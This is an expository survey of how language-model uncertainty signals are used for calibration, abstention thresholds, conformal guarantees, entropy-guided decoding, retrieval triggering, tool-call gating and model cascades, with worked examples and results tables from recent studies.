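Temperature scaling also can't correct a model that is confident and usually wrong, because with two options the top one's probability can't fall below 0.5, however large T gets. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in confidence that small models stated in words. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, a set of science questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

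Platt scaling, which Liu applied to token entropy, fits an S-shaped curve, σ(a · s + b). It avoids the floor because b can lower every probability, but it still assumes that accuracy follows a curve of that shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score, counts wrong as 0 and right as 1, and averages the outcomes of neighbours that are out of order. Take five answers, from lowest score to highest, with the outcomes wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The second and third are out of order, so each gets 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result as binning with bin edges set by the data.

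The example also shows a weakness of isotonic regression on small samples, since two right answers were enough to give the top bin a probability of 1. Merging scores into bins also creates ties. In the study of stated confidence, merging reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20 to about five, which leaves an operator few places to put a threshold.

With enough labels, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression seems to matter little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or fixed bins changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, and that temperature scaling was generally ineffective. All of these maps work only if higher scores go with higher accuracy, which wasn't true in half of the TruthfulQA categories that Liu tested.

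### The threshold comes from the costs

Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected value of giving it is

p · b − (1 − p) · c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An answer with p = 0.9 gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, and one with p = 0.7 loses 0.5.

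Abstaining usually has a downside, because the user still needs an answer and may have to wait for a person. If abstaining carries a penalty d, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (b + c). With d = 1, the threshold is 0.6, so the service should give some answers that it would otherwise withhold. The service can also pass the question to a larger model, which has its own penalty.

The formula needs a calibrated p. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of answers with a median confidence of 0.999. Its Platt map for that group multiplies the log-odds of the confidence by 0.25 and subtracts 0.45. For a confidence of 0.999, the log-odds are ln(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.91, so the map gives 0.25 × 6.91 − 0.45 = 1.28, which the sigmoid function σ converts to 0.78. A service with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore withhold an answer after calibration that it would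 have given based on the raw confidence.

### Accuracy against coverage

A stricter threshold raises accuracy on the answers that remain and lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text.

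The table shows Jev's accuracy on all questions and on the half where it was most confident. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Task | All questions | Most confident half | Withheld half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | sort bank customers' requests into 77 types | 79.7% | 96.3% | 63.1% |
| SIB-200 | identify topics in 205 language varieties | 81.5% | 98.2% | 64.8% |
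| ANLI | judge whether one text follows from another | 73.9% | 86.9% | 60.9% |
| Emotion | identify the emotion in a short text | 58.5% | 73.3% | 43.7% |

With the point values given earlier, answering 100 Banking77 questions earns about 80 points for right answers and loses 81 for wrong ones. Answering only the half on which the model is most confident earns 48 points and loses 7. On Emotion, even the most confident half loses about 17 points overall, so the service would need a much stricter cut-off or should not attempt the task.

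Abstaining also withholds correct answers. On three of the four datasets, more than 60% of the withheld answers were correct, and Obeso and colleagues lost over half of the correct answers when they stopped doubtful ones.

An operator who wants the best total should apply the 0.8 rule to each answer rather than to average accuracy. If the probabilities are calibrated, the answers that pass will be more than 80% accurate on average. Lowering the threshold until that average falls to 80% would add answers that are expected to reduce the total.

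Deußer and colleagues ran the same requests through two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities of the option codes from a single forward pass. On ANLI, Qwen's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 88.0% when it answered only half the questions, much like Jev's. Gemma's rose only from 53.9% to 63.2%, so abstaining helped the weakest model least.

### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

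A detector can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items are false, and a detector catches 70% of the false items with a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 35 of the 50 false items and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 35 of its 130 alarms (about 27%) are correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of false items, r is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate. If 20% of the items were false, the same detector would be right in 64% of its alarms. At 5%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7% for just half of the alarms to be right. A better model makes this harder, because it makes fewer errors for the detector to find.

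Some methods guarantee a limit on the false positive rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares a new question's uncertainty scores with those from questions that the model answered correctly. If 4 of 99 such questions score at least as high as the new question, the new question's conformal p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05. The method combines several scores and uses stricter cut-offs because each added score is another chance of a false alarm. But most alarms can still be false even when the false positive rate is guaranteed to be at most 10%, since 73% of the alarms were false at that rate in the example above.

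### Tuning a threshold on labelled examples

An operator can also skip the calibration map and pick the cut-off that works best on labelled data. Deußer and colleagues did this for tasks with yes-or-no questions. They used 1,000 labelled examples per dataset to choose a cut-off for each question, then applied it unchanged to the test set. They measured F₁, which is high only if a detector finds most of the positive items and most of the items it flags are positive. Each table cell shows F₁ with the default cut-off of 0.5, then with the tuned one.

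| Task | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms of service | 0.499 → 0.748 | 0.582 → 0.757 | 0.302 → 0.510 |
| 28 emotions | 0.243 → 0.353 | 0.255 → 0.323 | 0.211 → 0.267 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.717 → 0.833 | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.542 → 0.680 |
| Toxic messages | 0.786 → 0.793 | 0.779 → 0.793 | 0.703 → 0.735 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 → 0.204 | 0.000 → 0.179 | 0.066 → 0.142 |

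The largest gains came on requests that asked about many labels at once. On these requests, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, although "yes" was right only 4.1% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions. The tuned cut-offs for the emotions were therefore high, with a median of 0.86.

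Tuning the cut-off can't help when the score ranks examples poorly. Only 4.9% of the German clauses were void, Jev's AUROC on them was 0.784, and the best cut-off on the labelled sample was still 0.5. Tuning made Qwen's result on jailbreak attempts slightly worse, possibly because jailbreaks are rare and 1,000 examples contain few of them. F₁ also doesn't account for the actual costs, so an operator who knows b and c should choose the cut-off with the highest total value rather than the highest F₁.

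### What a conformal guarantee promises

Calibrated probabilities are only estimates. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, but about a set of answers instead of a single one. For a multiple-choice question, it returns every option it can't rule out, and this set contains the correct option at least, say, 90% of the time.

The standard method scores each of n labelled questions as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest, where α is the tolerated share of answer sets that miss the right option. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

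If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set includes the right option. This holds even for a poor model or a useless score, but a useless score will make the sets too large to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so the sets might contain the right option 99% of the time on an easy topic and 60% on a hard one. Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the right option "coverage", but "hit rate" is a clearer name because "coverage" is easy to confuse with the share of questions answered.

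A high hit rate doesn't make single answers reliable either. Suppose a system answers only when the set has one option. Of 100 questions, 60 have one-option sets, 10 of which are wrong, and the other 40 have sets that contain every option. The hit rate meets the 90% target, but 10 of the 60 answers that users see, or 17%, are wrong.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared that rule with thresholds that limit the error rate among the answers that pass. The procedure for setting these thresholds tries cut-offs from strict to lenient. At each one, it uses the labelled answers that pass to compute an upper bound on the error rate, with 90% confidence. It stops when the bound reaches the target. Certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 22 passing answers, even if all of them are correct, and certifying 5% requires at least 45.

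The 27 tests had a target error rate of 10% and covered nine kinds of changed data and three training runs. The models were fine-tuned beforehand, but the abstention rules don't change their weights.

| Rule | Model | Questions answered | Average error rate | Tests over 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cut-off, top probability | Qwen3-0.6B | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Certified cut-off, learned score | Qwen3-0.6B | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
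| Conformal sets with one option | Qwen3-0.6B | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| Certified cut-off, top probability | Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Certified cut-off, learned score | Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Conformal sets with one option | Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score is a logistic regression that uses the entropy, the top probability, the margin and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suspect that it does better because a top probability of 0.7 means something different with four options than with 77. The learned score still missed the target in some tests because the certificate holds only for data like the labelled set. When they certified thresholds on ordinary data alone, a 5% target was nearly unusable because the system abstained on almost every question from the changed data.

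### When the traffic or the settings change

The conformal proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have been any one of the labelled ones. This assumption can fail when users ask about new topics or when an operator changes how the model runs.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions the same but varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with a target hit rate of 90%. The hit rate was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the calibration settings differed, it averaged 63.9%, and with the worst ones it was 50.8%.

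Changing the temperature can remove the right answer from the set. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the second is right. A set that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 includes it. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, and the same cut-off excludes it. An operator can avoid this by always computing the score from the logits before applying the temperature. The effect of quantization is harder to avoid because quantization changes the weights slightly, so it requires new calibration.

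Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried calibrating under each of the twelve combinations of settings and using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This brought the hit rate back to the target in nearly every case, but made the sets larger.

A better score may also reduce the effect of new topics. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, keep the conformal method but take part of the score from the model's activations. For each sampled answer, they use the model's output matrix to convert the activations at every layer into token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. An answer scores higher the more the question raises its probability, summed over the layers. To get the final score, they rescale this number within each question and average it with the share of samples that gave the same answer.

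Wang and colleagues calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, using five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method left the right answer out of 11.9% of sets, compared with 14.4% for an earlier method that uses only the models' outputs, and the average set had 1.80 options instead of 2.17. The gain was small on medical questions with no change of subject. They claim that their score degrades less when the subject changes, not that the guarantee still holds. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the MMLU-Pro tests used 50 sampled answers per question. If none of the samples is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set.

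An operator can sometimes notice a broken guarantee without any labels, for example when nearly all the conformal sets are empty. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two models chose the right label 77% to 78% of the time on a new dataset, but their conformal sets never contained it. The models had been very confident on the calibration data, which made the cut-off so strict that almost no option met it on the new data, and 96% to 100% of the sets were empty.

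Another remedy is to adjust the threshold continuously. Adaptive conformal inference makes the sets slightly smaller after each hit and much larger after each miss, so that the hit rate drifts back to the target. *Green SARC* (2026) applied it to cost predictions for AI agents. When conversations got longer, a fixed threshold became needlessly cautious, with a hit rate of 98.8% instead of 90%, while the adaptive one returned to 90.0%. The true cost of a task is known as soon as the task ends, but most chat services don't find out whether an answer was right, so they would have to keep paying people to grade a sample.

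### Estimating accuracy over a slice of traffic

Since grading is expensive, it helps to know which traffic to grade. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates the accuracy of a group of answers, such as those on one topic. It records the probabilities of the top 20 candidates for each token and computes an approximate entropy from them. It then summarises each answer's entropies in eleven numbers, including the maximum, mean, sum and several percentiles. A small classifier turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is right, and the average of these probabilities over the group is the estimated accuracy.

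If a classifier gives 1,000 answers an average probability of 0.72 of being right, we can estimate that about 720 are right. This estimate can be accurate even if the classifier is poor at identifying which answers are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A bias that affects the whole group doesn't cancel out, so calibration matters more than ranking for this estimate.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models on ten sets of mathematics and science questions, training the classifier on some sets and estimating accuracy on the rest. When they trained it on one easy set and one hard one, its estimates were off by an average of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for gpt-oss-20b, with the other models in between. The mix of training questions affected the error most. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, with one training set,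 and 6 to 16 with four. Adding isotonic regression reduced the median error from 14 points to 12.

With errors this large, the method can't reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Its ranking of the groups was more reliable than its accuracy estimates, and even the average summed entropy of a group's answers, without a classifier, ranked the question sets well. The method is therefore best for deciding which topics to grade by hand. An instruction to write shorter solutions could shift the entropies without changing accuracy, so a sudden change in the estimate may have a harmless cause.

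### Showing confidence to users

A service can also give every answer, show its confidence and let the user decide. This works only if people read the number as intended and act on it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they interpreted confidence scores in conflicting ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

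In a later experiment, 5,151 people in the United States each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with cautious or confident wording. People rated answers shown with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those shown with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). Percentages led to the lowest initial trust, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred them.

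Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were right, and each person saw only one, so nobody could learn whether to rely on them. Learning this probably takes feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how much they relied on an assistant when they were told after each conversation whether it had been right, but not when they used it repeatedly without this feedback.

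Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, and they suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution. Part of that larger fall may just be the loss of the better opinion of the answer that the high-confidence label had given people at the start.

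## Can uncertainty guide an answer while it is being written?

Withholding a doubtful answer also discards whatever was right in it. A system that monitors the model's uncertainty at each token could instead intervene while the answer is being written, by choosing the next token differently, rewriting a passage, going back a few lines or looking something up. But uncertainty is harder to interpret in an unfinished answer than in a finished one.

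### Why an uncertain token is often harmless

Suppose a model is about to write "The bridge opened in 1930", and the year is wrong. If "The", "It" and "In" are about equally likely as the first word, the entropy there is about 1.1 nats. If the model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the entropy at the year is only 0.33 nats. A system that reacts where entropy is highest will react to "The" and miss the wrong year. Semantic entropy avoids this problem, but it needs finished answers to compare.

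Uncertain tokens are also common. *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) examined 50,000 tokens and found that 18% had an entropy above 1 nat, typically at content words and at points where several continuations would be valid. At that rate, a 200-token answer would contain about 36 uncertain tokens, which is more than the number of mistakes in most answers.

An uncertain token in a chain of reasoning may also mark a choice between two methods. *ERR+* (2026) describes earlier training experiments where suppressing high-entropy tokens lowered accuracy, and training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them. So high entropy can come from a missing fact, a free choice of wording or a useful choice of method, and each needs a different response.

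### Changing how the model picks tokens

Entropix, an open-source program from 2024, changes its sampling rule from token to token. It uses the entropy H and a second number, the varentropy, which is the variance of −ln p:

V = Σᵢ pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H)²

Varentropy distinguishes an even split between tokens from one likely token with many unlikely alternatives. Five equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.61 and a varentropy of zero, while one token at 0.5 with fifty others at 0.01 each has an entropy of 2.65 and a varentropy of 3.83. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) describes how Entropix can insert tokens at very uncertain points to make the model pause or reason step by step.

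There is very little evidence that this works. Entropix's developer, xjdr, calls the first results "incredible" in *entropix* but gives no figures. Kellogg (2024) was enthusiastic about the idea in *Why is entropix important?* but called the program "a fairly crude set of heuristics". Entropix never published a large-scale evaluation, according to Manifund's *cybernetic entropy controller*, a funding proposal for a successor.

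The successor sets a target entropy, measures how far each token is from it, and adjusts the sampling to close the gap. *Entropic-Time Inference* (2026) proposes similar feedback to control sampling, scheduling and attention together. In one forum experiment, Qwen3.5-2B solved 60% of 200 MATH problems without a controller and 63.5% with the best one. The seven-problem gain could easily be chance, especially as it came from the best of nine settings and seven of the others did worse than no controller. Those seven included all six that adjusted the temperature, perhaps because changing the temperature also changes the entropy that the controller is meant to correct.

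Evans and colleagues tested a different approach more thoroughly. Their method, EDEN, follows several continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total log-probability. It sets the number of branches at each step by dividing the entropy by its maximum, multiplying the result by a limit such as five, and rounding to a whole number of at least one. With a limit of five, a step at 60% of the maximum entropy would get three branches, and one at 10% would get one. Beam search, the standard version of this method, keeps three candidates at every step regardless of entropy. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B.

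| Test | Greedy | Vote over five samples | Beam search | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 78.7% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 27.4% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| SciBench (science) | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

Beam search also beat greedy decoding on all four tests, so part of EDEN's gain comes simply from searching. EDEN's lead over beam search is within the margin of error. The clearer benefit is that EDEN explored 15% to 50% fewer branches. A harmless choice between "The" and "It" adds some computation but shouldn't make the answer worse, because EDEN compares the branches before choosing one.

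Random sampling involves no such comparison, and exploring less when the model is unsure may work better there. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that takes the most probable token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise. With gpt-oss-20b, this raised the share of correct solutions from 48.7% to 55.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 56.1% to 59.9% on AIME 2025. The benefit mostly disappeared in a majority vote over 32 solutions, and a service that already uses greedy decoding would gain nothing.

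Li and colleagues also tested the opposite method, which raises the temperature as entropy rises. On GSM8K with a very small model, it scored 46.7% in a vote over 32 samples. A fixed rule that discards every token with a probability below 5% scored the same without using entropy. *ReSET* (2026), which tested models compressed to 4-bit numbers, likewise found that lowering the temperature helped at low-entropy tokens, while changing it at high-entropy tokens did little. It also found that a token's entropy depends strongly on the reasoning step around it, so a single entropy cut-off for a whole solution may mostly pick out the difficult steps.

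Token entropy shows that the model has a choice but not which option is better. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, used activations to score each candidate token separately:

new probability ∝ e^(−λE) × old probability

Here E measures how evenly a candidate's links to the prompt are spread over the prompt's tokens, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Correct candidates tended to have strong links to a few words, which gives them a low E. The method improved results on TruthfulQA by up to 8.6 points, but it was tested on models from the Llama 2 generation.

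### Asking the model to revise uncertain passages

The Entropy-Guided Loop lets the model finish a draft before it does anything. It then asks for a revision if any of three conditions holds:

- the perplexity of the draft is above 1.4
- the entropy of any token is above 1.5 nats
- at least three tokens have a probability below 0.5.

The model gets its draft back with a report that lists the uncertain tokens, their probabilities, the alternatives and a few words of context. In one example, a model was asked whether artificial general intelligence was likely by 2030. At a word that mattered to the answer, it had given "likely" 28% and "unlikely" 25%, and split the rest among three other words. The entropy of 1.56 nats triggered a revision, and the new answer acknowledged the uncertainty.

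Correa and de Matos report that the loop raised the quality of a small model's answers, as rated by people, from 78.3% to 94.7% of the level of a more expensive reasoning model. It revised 31% of the answers, so 100 questions took about 131 model calls. The total cost rose by more than the number of calls, about 72%, because the second call also has to process the draft and the report. Quality was 89.8% of the reasoning model's level when the report left out the alternatives the model had considered, so including them seems to help.

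These numbers need independent confirmation. If all of the 16.4-point gain came from 31% of the answers, those answers improved by an average of 53 points, which is a lot for a single revision. More than 10% of the tokens in the study's calibration data had a probability below 0.4. At that rate, almost any answer longer than a short paragraph would meet the third condition, and the loop would revise far more than 31% of answers. The timings are also inconsistent: one table lists about 1.2 seconds for a revision, and another lists 6 to 110 seconds for a whole query.

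The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a second call that only asks the model to check its answer. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the uncertainty report and how much from a second attempt. An unnecessary revision uses an extra call and can introduce errors. The failures Correa and de Matos list include over-correction, edits that cause new inconsistencies, and technical terms that look uncertain only because they are rare.

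### Rolling back code

Code is a better place to intervene, because a program can be run before it is finished. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, used this to test whether uncertainty can show where a program went wrong. Their system repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes code up to the next line break, and the system records the uncertainty of each token.
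2. The system temporarily completes the program so that it can run, then checks its syntax, runs the public tests and looks for repetition.
3. If the checks pass, the system keeps the new code.
4. If they fail, it deletes everything from the reported error onwards, and the model tries again from there.
5. If the error has no usable location, or the same location has failed more than twice in a row, the system goes back to the most uncertain statement instead.

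After each rollback, the system multiplies the weight of the failed path by 0.9, which makes the model slightly less likely to repeat it. The system uses uncertainty only to help choose how far back to go when the error message isn't enough, not to decide whether something is wrong.

The study covered seven models, eight uncertainty signals, five programming benchmarks and one set of security repairs. The baseline restarted from scratch after each failure, with the same total budget of 1,536 tokens. The full system beat this baseline by up to 0.26 in pass@1, the share of problems for which the returned program passes every hidden test. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on C++ problems, from 0.17 to 0.43.

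That gain shouldn't be credited to uncertainty, since the baseline also lacked error messages and the ability to keep code that already worked. An ablation with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval separates the effects of these components.

| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.23 |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty | 0.27 |
| Rollback guided by error messages | 0.33 |
| Rollback guided by both | 0.39 |

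Error messages and rollback raised the score by 0.10, and uncertainty added another 0.06, or about ten of the 164 problems. In a separate run on the same benchmark, restarting solved 23.2% of the problems, rollback to the reported error solved 32.3%, and the full system solved 41.5%, so the two parts contributed about equally. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact split is uncertain.

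The second run also suggests how uncertainty helped. With error messages alone, the system rolled back an average of 72 times per problem, apparently because it kept returning to the same place. With uncertainty, it needed only 13 rollbacks and about 30% fewer tokens. Some of this benefit may come simply from going back further. A rule that jumped to a random earlier line might also escape the loop, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

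On HumanEval, 86% of the uncertain statements were within three lines of the reported error, but only 226 of the 1,346 rollbacks to these statements had an error line to compare with. HumanEval programs are also short, so being within three lines does not locate an error very precisely.

Maximum token entropy and average negative logprob did slightly better overall than the other signals, including two that needed five forward passes per token. But no signal was best everywhere. For CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, pass@1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.44 depending on the signal, and maximum token entropy scored only 0.39. That range is wider than the 0.06 that uncertainty added in the ablation, but with a single run per setting, it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

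Uncertainty was highest at syntax errors, averaging 1.85, and much lower at errors such as an invalid value (0.70). The signal was therefore strongest for errors that a parser finds anyway. Uncertainty that doesn't indicate an error does little damage. If the system goes back to a line where the model was only choosing a variable name, it loses some working code and has to write it again, but it still uses the tests to decide whether to keep the result.

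### Searching when the model is unsure

A system can't check a factual answer by running tests, but it can search for evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The simplest systems search once, before the model answers. FLARE, from 2023, checks the token probabilities as the model writes. *L-RAG* (2026) explains that when one falls below a threshold, FLARE runs a search and has the model rewrite the doubtful part using the results.

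DRAGIN, from 2024, combines token entropy with attention weights to estimate how important each uncertain token is. As *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) notes, it also ignores stop words such as "the". This removes some of the harmless uncertainty. But *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that DRAGIN can act only after the uncertainty has appeared in the text.

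*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 such methods with always searching and never searching, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the simplest methods is an entropy gate. The model first answers without searching, and if the highest token entropy exceeds a threshold, the system searches once and the model answers again. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The last three datasets have multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document.

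| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | Entropy gate | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% (0.22) | 64.8% (1.39) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% (0.73) | 45.0% (2.07) | 48.0% (2.24) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% (1.00) | 23.8% (2.08) | 29.8% (2.14) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 37.2% (4.07) | 43.0% (2.56) |
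| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% (0.95) | 42.4% (2.85) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% (1.00) | 9.0% (3.10) | 13.4% (3.15) |

The gate is useful on TriviaQA, where the model can answer most questions without searching and irrelevant search results can lead to wrong answers. It triggered a search on only 22% of the questions and did slightly better than either fixed policy. On SQuAD and the multi-hop datasets, the gate triggered a search almost every time. It then gave the same accuracy as always searching but needed twice as many model calls, because the model had to write a first answer before the gate could measure that answer's entropy.

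DRAGIN did better than a single search on all three multi-hop datasets, but probably because it searched more often. IRCoT searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer, without measuring token uncertainty. It scored 43.8%, 45.4% and 13.8%, about the same as DRAGIN. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that DRAGIN was poor at identifying which questions the model could answer without help.

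A later comparison was even less favourable. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three OLMo-2 models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both FLARE and DRAGIN did worse than searching once at the start in all six combinations of model and dataset. On HotpotQA, DRAGIN also did worse than never searching. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) introduced a newer method that reacts to changes in entropy over several tokens instead of a single high value. In the *QuCo-RAG* tests, it beat one initial search in only two of the six combinations. Min and colleagues had less reason to tune these methods because they were promoting a rival one, but they did use the released code.

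One of their examples shows the wording problem. DRAGIN reported high uncertainty at "II", which the model was only copying from the question, and low uncertainty at the name of the wrong film director. A false alarm like this triggers an unnecessary search and may add irrelevant text to the prompt, while the real error goes undetected. Their own method checks whether the two names in a claim ever appear close together in a large body of training text, without using the model's uncertainty. It beat the best other method by 5 to 12 points, which is more evidence that confident errors are easier to catch with information from outside the model.

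Searching every time can also make answers worse. In the same study, one initial search cut Llama-3-8B's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 29.5% to 12.9%. A reliable signal of when to search would therefore be valuable, but token entropy seems to provide one mainly for simple questions that the model can often answer without searching.

### Holding back a tool call

Models also use tools, for example by writing a command that deletes a file or sends an email. A wrong command can do more harm than a wrong sentence, but the system has a chance to stop it because the model finishes writing the command before software runs it.

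*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's activations to estimate whether its tool call is right. After the model writes the call, the method, MICE, multiplies each layer's activations by the model's output matrix and records the most likely token at each position. This gives one draft of the call per layer. Drafts from the early layers are mostly nonsense, and later ones gradually approach the final version. If the drafts change sharply in the last few layers, the model may be uncertain about the call.

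A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A small classifier then uses these similarities and the probability of the call to predict whether the call is right. The probability excludes formatting tokens, which appear in every call and only add noise.

To test whether the predictions lead to good decisions, Subramani and colleagues define expected tool-calling utility. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses c points, and making no call earns 0. The system should make the call if its probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), the same rule as for abstaining. The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.9 when c = 9.

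The table shows the average points per request for Llama-3-8B. The recalibrated score uses only the call's probability, adjusted using labelled examples. MICE uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Score | c = 1 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated probability | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.100 | 0.024 |

Without recalibration, using the model's own probabilities lost 0.323 points per request at c = 9, which is much worse than making no calls at all. MICE did best at both levels of risk, but its gains were modest. About 42% of the model's calls seem to have been right, so a perfect detector would have earned about 0.42 points per request. At c = 9, MICE earned about 6% of that, mostly because it had to hold back nearly every call, including correct ones. MICE also did best on the two other models, although its advantage at c = 9 wasn't statistically significant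 for the smallest model.

Training MICE took 1,500 labelled calls to 50 tools, though 300 were enough to beat the best recalibrated probability. When Subramani and colleagues left one tool out of the training data and tested MICE on it, MICE did only about as well as the recalibrated probability. An operator who adds a new tool would therefore need labelled calls to that tool before the activations became useful. The labels also counted a call as right only if it matched the reference exactly. A call that did the same thing with a differently worded argument counted as an error, so the classifier may have learned to hold back some calls that would have worked.

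## Can uncertainty decide which queries need a larger model?

When a small model's answer is doubtful, a service can pass the question to a larger model instead of withholding the answer. Large models can cost many times more per answer, so using them only for hard questions could save a lot of money. But the small model's uncertainty can only show that its own answer may be wrong, and the larger model may get the same question wrong too.

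### What a cascade costs

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routers from cascades. A router picks a model based on the question, before any model answers. A cascade has the small model answer first and sends the question to a larger model if the answer looks doubtful. The cascade can use the answer's token probabilities, but it has to run the small model on every question.

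Suppose the small model costs 1 per question and the large one 10. If the cascade escalates a share r of the questions, the average cost is

1 + 10r

Suppose a query costs 1 unit on the small model and 10 on the large one. If the small model answers every query first and 30% are then escalated, the average cost per query is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is 60% less than sending everything to the large model. The saving disappears when 90% are escalated. A router that picks one model for each query before either runs, and sends 30% to the large model, has an average cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, plus the cost of the router itself.

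When the two models are closer in price, the cascade has to escalate fewer queries to save money. If the large model costs only three times as much as the small one, the saving disappears once r reaches two thirds.

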